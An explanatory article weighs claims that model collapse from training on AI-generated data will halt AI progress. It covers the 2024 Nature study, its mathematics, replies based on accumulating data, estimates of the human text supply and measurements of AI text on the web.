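# Will model collapse from synthetic data halt AI progress? Claims and rebuttals

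## What model collapse is and what the 2024 Nature study found

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when developers train successive generations of AI models on text or images made by earlier models. The term dates from 2023. Since then, sceptics have argued that AI output is filling the web and will slow, stop or even reverse AI progress. Others reply that the danger is a product of an artificial experimental set-up. The debate is largely about one study, published in Nature in 2024.

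A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word (a token), given the words before it. It generates text by repeatedly picking from those probabilities. Developers build the model mainly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses a very large body of mostly web text. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage on a narrower body of text. Researchers measure test error (or loss), which is how badly the model predicts real data it did not train on. For language models, they usually report it as perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the model predicts roughly as well as a guess among 34 equally likely words. Synthetic data are text, images or other data generated by a model rather than produced by people or measurement.

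### The definition and the mechanism

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2023) named the effect "model collapse", adapting "mode collapse", an older term for image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture. The revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), appeared in *Nature* in July 2024 and distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the data, meaning rare cases such as uncommon facts, words or styles. In late collapse, the model converges on something that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variety. Early collapse is harder to notice because an average over all the test data can hide a loss in the rare cases.

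They trace both stages to three kinds of error that build up over generations. A generation is one round of training a model and sampling data from it to train the next one.

- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. A rare item may simply fail to turn up in the data that one model passes to the next.
- Functional expressivity error comes from a model that cannot represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Unlimited data would not help.
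- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for instance from biases of the training algorithm or a poor choice of objective.

Sampling error, the first of the three, is the main one, and it recurs in every generation. Without the other two errors, an expressivity error would do damage only in the first generation, because the second model could copy the first exactly. A more expressive model may offset the sampling noise or reproduce it more faithfully. The preprint listed only two kinds of error and had not yet separated the second and third.

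### A rare fact, followed through the generations

Sampling error alone can permanently remove a rare fact. Suppose a fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 training examples, and a model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly. The next model trains only on 1,000 samples from the first. Each sample misses the fact with probability 0.999, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If all of them miss it, the new model gives the fact a probability of zero, and the fact cannot return because no later training set contains it.

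If the fact survives the first round, it can still be lost by chance in the next. A formula from Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, gives about a 53% chance that the fact has disappeared by the second generation and 84% by the tenth. A fact that starts with 20 copies in the 1,000 has only around a 3% chance of being lost over ten generations. Suresh and colleagues find that the time it takes to lose a word is generally roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data.

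In this design, which researchers call replacement, each generation trains only on the previous model's output. The Nature paper's general framework allows a mix of original human data, the previous generation's data and new output, but its mathematical results cover only training on new output, and keeping the human data changes the outcome.

Under replacement, outcomes inevitably drop out one after another until only one remains. The chance that a given outcome is the survivor equals its share of the original data. This is total collapse, and it is far slower than the loss of a rare fact. Population geneticists study the same process as genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a population of fixed size, and their formulas apply directly. *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, by Baxter, Blythe and McKane, gives a formula for two variants. For two equally likely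 outcomes and 1,000 samples per generation, the average time to total collapse is 2 × 1,000 × ln 2, or about 1,400 generations. However many outcomes there are, the average number of generations stays below about twice the number of samples. *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms*, by Ferretti and Ribeca (2023), explains why. Entropy, a measure of variety, falls at a rate proportional to the number of remaining variants, so a population that starts with more variety also loses it faster.

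The first outcome can disappear long before total collapse. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 outcomes with a million samples per generation. The first outcome vanished after about 46 generations on average, whereas the genetic formula predicts that total collapse would take about two million. They then repeatedly trained a small neural network on its own predictions of a sequence with 30 possible states, drawing 100,000 samples each time. Over 100 repetitions, the first state disappeared after about 311 generations on average, and the spread of these times matched a formula that includes only sampling noise. This is decent evidence that sampling error is the main cause of the losses, at least in a network of that size. Benati and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

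### The Gaussian theorem

The central theorem of the Nature paper concerns a different toy model, in which each generation fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the previous generation's samples and then draws the same number of new samples from it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, as the generations continue forever, the variance shrinks to zero, so the samples lose all their variety, and the average squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean grows without limit. The mean follows a random walk because each generation adds a small sampling error and nothing pulls the estimate back towards the truth. By the approximation in the preprint, the average squared distance grows at every step by the original variance divided by the sample size. With 1,000 samples, 100 generations move the mean by about a third of the original standard deviation.

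Suresh and colleagues show that in any single run the mean settles at a finite value, because its steps shrink along with the variance. The average over runs grows without limit only because of a few rare runs in which the variance becomes very large before it shrinks, and the mean moves far from its starting value. They also show that the variance collapses over a number of generations roughly proportional to the sample size, so large samples delay the collapse a great deal.

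The preprint's simulations with small generative models largely matched what the theory predicts. Shumailov and colleagues fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, with a thousand samples per generation. By generation 50 the fit no longer resembled the original, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a point. An image model trained on handwritten digits produced a blur of all the digits at generation 20.

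### The language experiment

There is no such theorem for language models, and the evidence comes from one set of experiments. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each block, producing an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that data set and repeated the process for nine generations, in five runs with different random seeds.

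The continuations came from a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and outputs the most probable one at the end. Because beam search favours probable text, it reduces rare phrasing in addition to any loss from sampling error.

The model had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. The team then tried two regimes. In the first, later generations saw no human data, and the team reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This seems to mean a rise of 20 to 28 points, not a change from 20 to 28, because the model trained on real data already had a perplexity of 34 and the perplexity axis on the preprint's chart runs from 35 to 60. In the second regime, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and the team reports only minor degradation.

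The generated text changed in two ways. A growing share of it consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, which is consistent with a loss of the tails. Later models also produced a few sequences that the first model would never have generated. The famous example is of this second kind. Its prompt was a passage about who designed English parish church towers in the Middle Ages. The first model continued with a muddled but recognisable passage on Revival architecture. At generation 5 the output was a long list of languages, and at generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits: black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed.

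Text generators are prone to repetition anyway, so the team penalised repeated phrases to check whether repetition alone explained the result. Perplexity doubled compared with the original. The penalty pushed each model towards less likely continuations, and the models trained on those did even worse.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to the models people worry about. OPT-125m was small and old by the time Nature published the paper; GPT-3, from 2020, has 1,400 times as many parameters. More importantly, the team fine-tuned a model already pretrained on human text, whereas the fear about a polluted web concerns pretraining itself. Shumailov and colleagues did not test larger models or train without fine-tuning. They say they could easily have done both but chose not to because of the carbon emissions, since even the small experiments took weeks. The preprint is more guarded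 on this point than the Nature paper, noting that with fine-tuning "only early signs of model collapse can be detected". The direction of the overall bias is debatable. Fine-tuning may understate the damage because it keeps each model close to its pretrained starting point, while replacement and beam search both push the results the other way.

### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that much of the argument is about a word. They went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper:

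1. a catastrophic rise in test error;
2. any rise in test error compared with training on real data alone;
3. a test error that grows without bound over the generations;
4. variance that shrinks towards zero;
5. a change in the scaling law, the regular relation between the amount of training data and test error;
6. the disappearance or blending of whole clusters of real data;
7. the disappearance of the tail;
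8. the appearance of output that has no counterpart in the real data.

The definition of collapse can determine whether researchers report it. In one case they describe, a research group trained an image generator partly on its own output, saw the error double by the fifth generation and then level off, and reported collapse. A second group looked at the same chart and concluded that collapse had been avoided, because it counted only an endless rise in error as collapse, while the first group counted any rise.

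Schaeffer and colleagues find the same inconsistency in the work of Shumailov's team. They point out that the preprint defines collapse as losing the tails of the distribution and blending its clusters, but in the Gaussian case the distance from the true distribution grows because the mean drifts, which is neither. The point about the mean is correct but a little unfair to the Nature version, where the theorem also proves that the variance vanishes, which fits the definition of late collapse well enough.

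Their reading of the language experiment is a stronger objection. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the models lost quality but the loss did not keep growing. In their view, these results show collapse in the sense of output with no counterpart in the real data, but not in the sense of unbounded test error, blended clusters or a vanished tail. The lasting rise in perplexity would also count as collapse if the term covers any rise in test error. They do not count the drift towards more probable text as a loss of the tail, which seems too strict, because the drift at least hints at one.

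Schaeffer and colleagues also question how soon collapse would occur. Even in the simple model of repeated sampling, total collapse takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, and at that scale total collapse is no practical concern. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing even the onset of collapse. That conclusion is too strong, because rare facts can disappear early. A fact that appears once in the training data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, whether the sample is a thousand or 15 trillion, and simulations by Benati and colleagues show rare outcomes disappearing very early. A huge data set does protect everything that occurs in it many times.

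Schaeffer and colleagues' other main complaint is that replacement is unrealistic, since nobody deletes the existing web data after training a model. Much of the public alarm after the Nature paper was about future models becoming useless, which they think is unlikely. But they expect future models to lose some of the rare cases in the tail of the real data, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

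## The case that AI-generated text will halt progress

The Nature experiment does not by itself imply that AI progress will stop. Sceptics also need claims about how much human text exists and who is writing the new text. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. Progress in AI depends on ever more good data.
2. Developers have nearly used up the text that people have written.
3. AI models write a growing share of new web text.
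4. Developers cannot reliably filter that text out.
5. Training on it makes models worse.

Sceptics draw three conclusions from this chain, often without distinguishing between them. The most drastic is that models will become useless. A more moderate one is that progress will level off. The mildest is that models will lose rare knowledge and variety, which could happen even while they improve in other ways.

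### The supply of human text

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that leading language models have trained on about 2.7 times more text each year. The estimate appears in *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The quality of the text also matters. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* describes a small-scale study that compared the contributions of data and model improvements between 2019 and 2025, and found that most of the progress in pretraining came from data.

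But quality can partly replace quantity, which weakens the first premise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report attributes this to pruning, deduplication and curation. Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote the Nature paper, similarly said in Fortune (2024) that developers do not necessarily need ever larger models.

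The usual source for the second premise is Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), *Will we run out of data*, also from Epoch AI. They estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of public human text good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text more than once. They give an 80% chance that developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. A rough check gives a similar date, since training sets growing 2.7-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach about 300 trillion by 2027.

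How soon developers use up the stock of text depends heavily on how they train. Many "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than would be most efficient for training, because a small model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers who overtrain by a factor of 5 will use up the stock by 2027, and that those who overtrain by a factor of 100 would have done so by 2025.

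The same group has also changed its forecast before. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, and two years later it moved the date to 2028. It had learned that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five, and that models can train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. The 2025 report uses roughly the same estimate of the stock and says it could run out before 2030. Its companion summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030*, finds enough human text to last until at least 2027.

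Some prominent figures think training text has already run out. Elon Musk has claimed that all human data for AI training "has been exhausted", and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both and disagrees, pointing out that almost all current models were built on data from the public web. The Epoch AI estimate likewise leaves out private text such as instant messages.

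Even if the second premise is true, progress need not stop when the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues, the main source for the shortage that sceptics cite, calculated that developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed stock of text, with gains worth up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before they levelled off. They expected new techniques to keep progress going after that. Epoch AI's later report adds that images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, if training on them proves as useful. Stanford HAI, however, finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining.

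### AI text on the web

The best current figures for the third premise come from a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). It sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from January 2021 to July 2026. In the last sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%.

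The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. But the figure matches a separate study of the Internet Archive by Dolezal and colleagues, who found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. Both Pew figures also include pages that AI only partly wrote, because Pew counted every page that scored 0.2 or more on the detector's scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI).

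AI text is much more common in some parts of the web than in others. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. It also flagged 0.2% to 0.6% of .edu and .gov pages from before ChatGPT existed, so university and government sites still contain very little AI text.

The detector is a language model made by the company Pangram, and it looks for statistical differences in word choice and sentence structure. It flagged about 1% of all pages from 2021 and 2022, when the web held hardly any AI text, so it wrongly flags roughly one human page in a hundred. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's flagship commercial model, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. But because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates as these models, would agree on about 90%. Pew's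 kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.61. If the two models flag similar shares of pages, this implies that both flagged only about half of the pages that at least one flagged. The overall percentages are therefore much more reliable than the classification of any one page. Neither check measures how much AI text both models miss.

This bears on the fourth premise. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, says technology companies can't really filter out AI-generated content. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large computing society, reported in May 2025 that no detection method had entirely succeeded. But a filter can be useful without classifying every page correctly. A developer who wrongly discarded 1% of human text would lose little data, and a filter that caught most AI pages would greatly reduce their share. Whether that reduction is enough depends on how much AI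 text it takes to harm a model, and one theorem about simplified models implies that even 1% can do so.

Some people compare text from before ChatGPT to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945 and is useful in radiation detectors because it contains no fallout. The comparison works for new text, since nobody can be sure that a new web page is free of AI writing. It works less well for old text, because steel can be used only once, while developers can copy old text as often as they like, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008. AI pages therefore threaten the growth of the supply of human text, and models' knowledge of recent events, more than they threaten what models can already learn.

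The fifth premise rests mainly on the Nature study, in which the damage was minor when the team kept a tenth of the human data. A web that mixes human and AI text is much closer to that condition than to training on AI output alone. The damage would be severe only if AI text crowded out human writing. Some sceptics argue that it will, because AI takes away people's income from writing.

### What the sceptics conclude

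In *Bubble Trouble*, an essay from spring 2024, the technology writer Ed Zitron argues that progress will level off. Zitron says that the AI boom needs "more high-quality data than currently exists" to get any further, and that output from other models is no substitute because it is "somewhere between useless and actively harmful as training data". The essay also uses the researcher Jathan Sadowski's term "Habsburg AI", named after the inbred royal dynasty.

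Zitron's best question is how models that make errors could produce the data to correct them. This is a fair question about unchecked output, but much less so where a developer can test each answer. Zitron admits to "conflating two problems", the AI text that developers scrape from the web by accident and the synthetic data they make on purpose, but maintains that the result is the same. The prediction that progress would stall at the level of early 2024 was wrong. By September 2025, Epoch AI could point to large benchmark improvements and saw no obvious evidence of a barrier to further progress.

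In May 2025, Steven Vaughan-Nichols, a columnist at the technology site The Register, made the most drastic claim, predicting that investment would continue until "AI answers are so bad even a brain-dead CEO can't ignore it" (quoted in Futurism). The five premises do not support this prediction. Even if every new training run produced a worse model, a company could keep selling the old one, so the worst outcome would be stagnation and increasingly dated knowledge.

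"Model Collapse Is Already Happening, We Just Pretend It Isn't", a post on the Communications of the ACM blog from 25 March 2026, makes a milder claim than its title. The extract that Mind Matters reprints describes "a slow erosion of variance", in which text still reads well but carries less information per sentence. It compares this to a photocopy of a photocopy, which is still legible by the tenth copy but has lost its detail. This is the third conclusion, a loss of variety, and the one closest to the mathematics of sampling.

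Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, extends the same idea to minority groups in Communications of the ACM. By definition, these groups make up a small part of the data, so a model that loses its tails could lose these groups entirely. Koyejo presents this as a possibility that has not been well studied. In the same article, Yunzhen Feng of New York University supports a weaker form of the second conclusion, saying that carelessly mixing real and synthetic data can still give similar performance, but only with much more data, computing power and money.

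Zakhar Shumaylov and Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the Nature paper, differ in how alarmed they are. Shumaylov told Zitron that model collapse was already happening. A year later, Gal told Communications of the ACM that it was an important consideration but not the imminent disaster some news coverage had described. He advised companies to avoid training on data their own models had generated.

### Signs said to be visible already

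One supposed sign of model collapse is the poor quality of the sources in AI search. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and Vaughan-Nichols complains that they now find pages full of bad AI-written answers. That may well be true, but it concerns what the system reads when it answers, not what the model learned in training, so even a model that has not collapsed can repeat a bad page.

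Vaughan-Nichols's supporting evidence fits that reading. Futurism reports that in a study by Bloomberg researchers, 11 language models gave far more "unsafe" answers, meaning harmful, illegal or misleading ones, with retrieval than without it. If damage from training were the cause, the models should have done badly without retrieval too.

A second sign is that much text now sounds the same. On pages published after the release of ChatGPT, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from about 6 to 11 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. Use of a group of words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. This is good evidence that the web is becoming more uniform, which would affect any model trained on it. But the same change would occur if more people used the same few chatbots, so it is not evidence that newer models have less variety than older ones.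 To test that, researchers would have to compare successive models' answers to the same questions.

The third sign is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a personality setting called "Nerdy". In training, OpenAI encouraged a playful style with a reward signal that unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

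The habit of mentioning goblins then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model mentioned goblins more often, some of its output went into the fine-tuning data, and training on that output strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes the episode as a sign of a deeper problem in AI training.

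This episode differs from model collapse, although a model's own output was making a flaw worse from one version to the next. In model collapse, sampling error makes rare things disappear, whereas here a reward made a rare word common. In population genetics terms, this is selection rather than drift. The episode does support a narrower worry, that a developer who reuses model output can pass on a quirk without noticing. But OpenAI's explanation does not involve AI text from the web, and a cleaner web would not have prevented the overuse of "goblin".

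## The reply that new data are added to old data

In the Nature experiment, later generations trained on none of the original human data or only a tenth of it. Old web pages stay online after a developer finishes a model, so the next model can train on them along with whatever people and machines have published since. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), the best-known reply to the Nature study, builds on this fact. In its setting, called accumulation, each generation's output is added to all the earlier data, including the original human data. Real training sets have grown in a similar way, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third.

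Their version of accumulation is pessimistic in one respect, because no new human data arrive after the first generation. The human share of the training data falls to a half, then a third, and reaches a tenth by the tenth generation.

### Experiments with accumulating data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new data set of the same size, and the team trained a fresh model either on the new data alone or on the old and new data combined. Training from scratch is closer to the worry about a polluted web than the Nature experiment, which only fine-tuned an already trained model. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data here are synthetic.

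The smallest model began with a test loss of 1.82, a perplexity of about 6. By the fourth generation, the loss rose to 2.39 under replacement (a perplexity of about 11) but fell slightly to 1.74 under accumulation. The larger models followed the same pattern. The team also tried a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often. Replacement then did far more damage, raising the loss to 9.85 by the tenth generation. Under accumulation, the loss was 1.75 at the fourth generation.

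When data accumulate, later models train on a larger data set that also retains the older data. To separate the two effects, the team ran a control in which the latest model generated an entirely synthetic data set as large as the accumulated one. In this control, the loss at the fourth generation was 2.18. Size therefore explains about a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation, and keeping the old data explains the rest.

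The small improvement under accumulation is weak evidence that synthetic stories are useful. Each model made one pass through its data, so the fourth-generation model trained four times as long as the first. In a smaller run on a fifth of TinyStories, accumulation cut the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth generation, but training on the original stories three times cut it to 1.99.

Results for other kinds of data were less uniform. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, learned the three-dimensional shapes of molecules from 40,000 examples. Its test loss stayed roughly level over eight generations under accumulation but rose under replacement, mostly in the first generation trained on synthetic data.

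The image models were variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short code and generate new pictures from random codes. The team trained them on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models eventually produced a single kind of face. Under accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly. The faces still differed in major ways such as gender, but details such as glasses no longer seemed to appear. The model could still reconstruct a real photograph of someone wearing glasses, but it rarely generated glasses in new faces, so accumulation did not prevent the loss of the tail in its output.

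### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the contrast with linear regression, extending an earlier analysis of replacement by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. Each example has d input numbers and a label. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance s². A model estimates the d weights from T examples by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line. Its test error is the average squared error of its predictions on new inputs, leaving out the noise that no model could predict. For the first model, which trains on real labels, this error averages

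s²d / (T − d − 1).

More noise or more weights to estimate increase the error, and more examples reduce it.

To make the next batch, the model labels the same T inputs with its own predictions and adds fresh noise of variance s². Here eₙ is the error in the weights of model n, and rₙ is the error that the noise in batch n alone would cause. For the first model, e₁ = r₁.

If new data replace the old, the second model trains only on the first model's labels, so it reproduces the first model's error and adds its own: e₂ = r₁ + r₂. After n generations the error is r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Because the noise in each batch is independent, the average squared errors add up, and the test error is n times the first model's.

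Under accumulation, model n + 1 trains on n + 1 batches of equal size with the same inputs, and least squares gives the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first n batches average out to model n. The new batch alone would give model n plus some new noise. Therefore

eₙ₊₁ = [n·eₙ + (eₙ + rₙ₊₁)] / (n + 1) = eₙ + rₙ₊₁ / (n + 1).

The new noise enters with a weight of only 1/(n + 1), because it affects only one batch among n + 1. Squaring the weights gives a test error of

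s²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow, so the error never rises more than 65% above the first model's.

In the control, all n + 1 batches come from model n and each has its own noise. Averaging them divides the variance of the noise by n + 1 rather than (n + 1)². The multiplier becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, though very slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves more generally that entirely synthetic data sets must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations to keep the error bounded. In the paper's simplest case, estimating an average, the error stays below twice the first model's if the data set doubles every generation, which soon becomes expensive.

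For example, if s² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101, the first model's error is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Later errors are as follows.

| Generation | Replacement | All synthetic, same size as accumulation | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 |

### Bounded error is not falling error

The bound rules out runaway error in this setting, and so rules out the sceptics' most drastic conclusion. But the error under accumulation never falls below 0.1. The tenth model trains on 11,010 examples and has a higher error than the first, which trained on 1,101. If all 11,010 examples were real, the error would be about 0.009. Progress in AI requires falling error, so this result alone does not refute the claim that progress will level off.

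So whether accumulation "avoids collapse" depends on which of the eight definitions in the literature one uses. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) count a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. The tenth model has collapsed by that standard, since its error is 0.155, about 17 times the 0.009 with natural data.

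The example includes no new human data. If every generation after the first adds 1,101 fresh human labels for the same inputs alongside the synthetic batch, the same algebra gives an error of about 0.02 at the tenth generation, and the error keeps falling. If the synthetic batches were discarded, the error at the tenth generation would be 0.01. In this model, unfiltered synthetic data slow progress but do not stop it, as long as new human data keep arriving.

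The bound also depends on the errors being random, so that they partly cancel. If every generation distorts the data in the same direction, the distortions add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit. It grows slowly, reaching about 1.9 times the distortion from a single round by generation 10 and about 6.5 times by generation 1,000.

Sampling temperature is a distortion of this kind. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that it can eventually erase all the information in the original data, even when the old data stay in the training set and a limited amount of fresh data arrives each round. In one limiting case, the model ends up producing almost nothing but a single output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no such damage in their low-temperature run with accumulated data, but its four generations may have been too few to reveal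 it.

### How 1% synthetic data can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, whose analysis Gerstgrasser's team had extended, came back with a much more pessimistic theorem. In *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), they and a co-author consider a training set that keeps growing while a fixed share of it, p, stays synthetic. The synthetic labels come from the wrong weights. The average squared difference between the wrong labels and the right ones, leaving noise aside, is c². With n examples in total and n much larger than d, the test error is approximately

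s²d/n + p²c².

The first term shrinks as the data set grows, but the second stays the same. With plenty of data, the model's weights approach a blend of the right and wrong weights, so its predictions are off by a fraction p of the discrepancy. Squaring that gives p²c². If 1% of the data are synthetic, the error cannot fall below c²/10,000, so beyond some point more data hardly help. This is the source of the claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause model collapse.

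With s² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, a synthetic share of 1% creates a floor of 0.0001, and the first term is larger than that until the data set reaches a million examples. With a share of 10%, roughly what the Pew Research Center found across the web in July 2026, the floor is 0.01 and exceeds the first term after 10,000 examples. Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for a large language model. The theorem shows that a small share of flawed data can eventually stop progress, but this may take a very long time.

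The result assumes that p and c² stay fixed. A developer can lower p by filtering out more of the AI text, and c² should fall if the models that write the synthetic data improve. Dohmatob and colleagues examine the second possibility and find that if each new model trains on a mixture with plenty of real data and then generates the next synthetic batch, the floor disappears after enough rounds and larger data sets help again. In their experiments, however, this procedure still did worse than training on the real part of the mixture alone. They also doubt that it is practical, because it requires a lot of real data, repeated training and a reliable way to tell real data from synthetic.

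The theorem covers any data that differ systematically from the test data, whether or not AI generated them. If 1% of human-written examples contained the same mistake, they would create the same kind of floor.

The team's experiments only partly support the theorem. The performance of small networks trained on handwritten digits leveled off when part of the data was synthetic. In the language test, which used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and BabiStories, a remake of TinyStories, moderate shares of synthetic data slowed the improvement from additional data. Dohmatob and colleagues expect a plateau to follow but did not observe one. They also found that synthetic data can harm larger models more, which matters because developers have relied on making models larger. When they trained on synthetic stories alone, smaller models outperformed larger ones beyond about 30 billion tokens.

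### Fixed training budgets

Accumulation also has a practical problem, since each model needs more computing power to train than the last. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of Gerstgrasser's co-authors, tested a compromise in which all the data stay in a growing pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. The share of real data in a typical sample therefore shrinks towards zero.

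They tried this in five settings, from fitting bell curves to pretraining language models on TinyStories. With a fixed budget, the error in every setting ended up higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. The derivation above suggests that this happens because, although each sample adds its own noise, each new batch changes the pool less than the one before, so later models keep drawing on nearly the same material.

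Kazdan and colleagues also studied the Gaussian model from the Nature paper. Its variance shrinks to zero when new data replace old data. They prove that when the data accumulate instead, the average variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original. The loss is about 0.2% with 1,000 samples per generation and about 16% with 10.

In their most useful experiment for developers, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on various mixtures of real and synthetic data. The real data came from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia data set of instructions and answers. The synthetic data were 55,000 usable answers that the model generated after being fine-tuned on HelpSteer2. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding around a thousand synthetic ones reduced the test error. With more real examples, additional synthetic data almost always increased it. Data sets of purely real examples even beat mixtures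 with ten times as many real examples. This is strong evidence against careless mixing, at least in fine-tuning. But the only quality check on the synthetic answers was a length limit, and developers who make synthetic data on purpose usually select them more carefully.

### How much human data is enough

In 2026 several news reports suggested that hardly any human data are needed to prevent collapse. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that one human-made data point could be enough "even if all the other data is AI-generated". King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, quotes the physicist Yasser Roudi as saying that one data point stops models "from generating gibberish".

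The underlying paper, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), is narrower. It studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. It shows that adding one outside data point in every round of retraining can be enough to stop the model from collapsing onto a few outputs, however many synthetic examples each round includes.

A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. Their formula for the long-run behaviour implies that, with m human examples per round, the estimates vary around the true values about as much as estimates from only 2m human examples would. The match is exact for the Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts. A model given one human example per round is therefore about as accurate as one fitted to two examples. To match a model trained once on 1,000 human examples, a developer would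 need about 500 fresh ones in every round. Jangjoo and colleagues also warn that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one analysed in their paper.

Other work suggests that more real data is needed. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models trained on mixtures with 10% to 20% synthetic data maintained performance over one to three rounds of training. This result is useful to a developer planning the next model, but it covers too few rounds to reveal slow drift. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a sufficiently high share of real data is critical for stability. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and the amount needed is greater than earlier work implied.

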